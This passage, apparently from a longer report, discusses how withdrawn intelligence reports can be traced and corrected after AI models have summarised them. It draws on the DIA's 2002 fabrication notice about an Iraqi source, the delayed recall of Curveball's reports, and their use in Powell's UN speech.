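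Staff cannot trace every document that used the report if the logs are missing or incomplete. Suppose the report went into 5 summaries and each summary went into 4 briefings. If the records capture 90% of the links at each step, staff will find on average 4.5 of the summaries and 16.2 of the 20 briefings. About 4 briefings will stay uncorrected, since staff who miss a summary will usually also miss the briefings built on it. Logs that contain only citations would omit summaries that used the report without citing it. Complete input logs would include these, but also summaries that ignored the passage, so a person would have to read the summaries to see which ones used it.

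If staff remove the report but leave a model's earlier summaries in the search index, another model can retrieve the missile claim from one of them and cite it as though it were a separate source. Removing the report also does not change a model that an agency has already trained on it.

A correction can also fail because the reader cannot open it. A full notice would explain what was wrong with the source, so it might belong in the same compartment as the report. The duty officer, who read the claim on the Secret network, could not open that notice. She needs a Secret version, which could be as short as "Report 0417-883 withdrawn; do not rely on it." If her summary had no endnotes, the notice would have to identify the summary and the sentence instead of the report number. Originator control could help, because Agency A had to approve the wider distribution and should know who received it.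 But an agency can still leave out an important reader. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service withdrew its report on Iraqi chemical weapons without telling the prime minister's office.

### The 2002 fabrication notice

One source who seemed to support Curveball was an Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, brought to the DIA in February 2002. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories for biological weapons research. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that his DIA debriefer thought someone had coached him and that he had embellished much of his information. But the DIA's March 2002 report called him "reliable" and omitted these doubts, so even people who read it would not have learned of them.

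The warnings and the uses of his information then overlapped:

| Date | Warning | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | The CIA records that the DIA has ended contact with him as a suspected fabricator | |
| May 2002 | The DIA issues a fabrication notice | |
| July 2002 | A senior intelligence officer warns the State Department | A paper for senior policymakers cites him |
| October 2002 | | The national intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons cites him |
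| February 2003 | A Defense Department expert working at the CIA warns a colleague by email | Secretary of State Colin Powell cites him at the United Nations |

The May notice described his information as "unreliable and, in some instances, pure fabrication". But the DIA did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, according to the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), so the report stayed in analysts' databases with no sign that anyone doubted it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize which report came from him, which was not always obvious from the text. The DIA explained that it had meant the notice only to "warn the intelligence community", according to a later Senate report summarized in Orton's *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (2019).

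People who knew about the problem also failed to stop the mistake. A DIA official aware of the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech, but he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he did not realize the speech referred to the same man. The Defense Department expert recognized the man and wrote in an email the day before the speech that he "was deemed a fabricator". The CIA official who received the email thought this was an exaggeration. He assumed that if a notice existed, the agency's weapons analysts must have known about it. In a speech a year later, quoted in The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*, CIA director George Tenet acknowledged that they had missed it.

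The WMD Commission judged that reissuing the report with a recall notice would probably have prevented the error in Powell's speech. It would have done much less to change the overall assessment of Iraq's weapons. The commission considered the effect of INC sources on that assessment "negligible".

The DIA later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the notice attached. But in 2005 the WMD Commission found that the intelligence agencies still had no system for tracking which finished papers and briefings had used which sources. Staff could correct the original report without knowing where else its information had been used. A complete log of a model's inputs would provide much of this missing information for the summaries the model writes.

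The recall of Curveball's reports took longer than the notice about the major. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that his reporting was "all false", but the agency did not declare it a fabrication until May 2004. The agencies then recalled 101 reports. The CIA's inspector general attributed the delay to disagreements among analysts, efforts to interview Curveball and managers' wish to let the investigation in Iraq finish. The agencies could have sent an interim warning, such as "source under review", much earlier without settling whether he was lying.

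Agencies can also disagree about whether to recall a report. The CIA concluded that the INC was directing a second source cited in the October 2002 estimate. The DIA, which had issued that source's reports, still had not recalled them by March 2005. A model's summary that uses such a report should mention the dispute, because readers could otherwise wait years for a recall to alert them.

### When the decision has already been carried out

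Powell spoke on February 5, 2003, and the invasion of Iraq began the following month. The agencies notified Congress about the major in January 2004, when they could still correct the record and try to prevent similar mistakes but could no longer affect Powell's speech or the decision to invade.

The patrol-boat commander would face the same limit on a smaller scale. If the commander had moved the ship out of range on May 4, the ship could return after the recall on May 20, having spent 16 days away from its post. If the commander had sunk the boat, the recall could help investigators and keep anyone from using the same report to justify another attack, but the crew would still be dead. A promise to correct the summary later can therefore reasonably replace a check only to the extent that the commander can reverse the decision.
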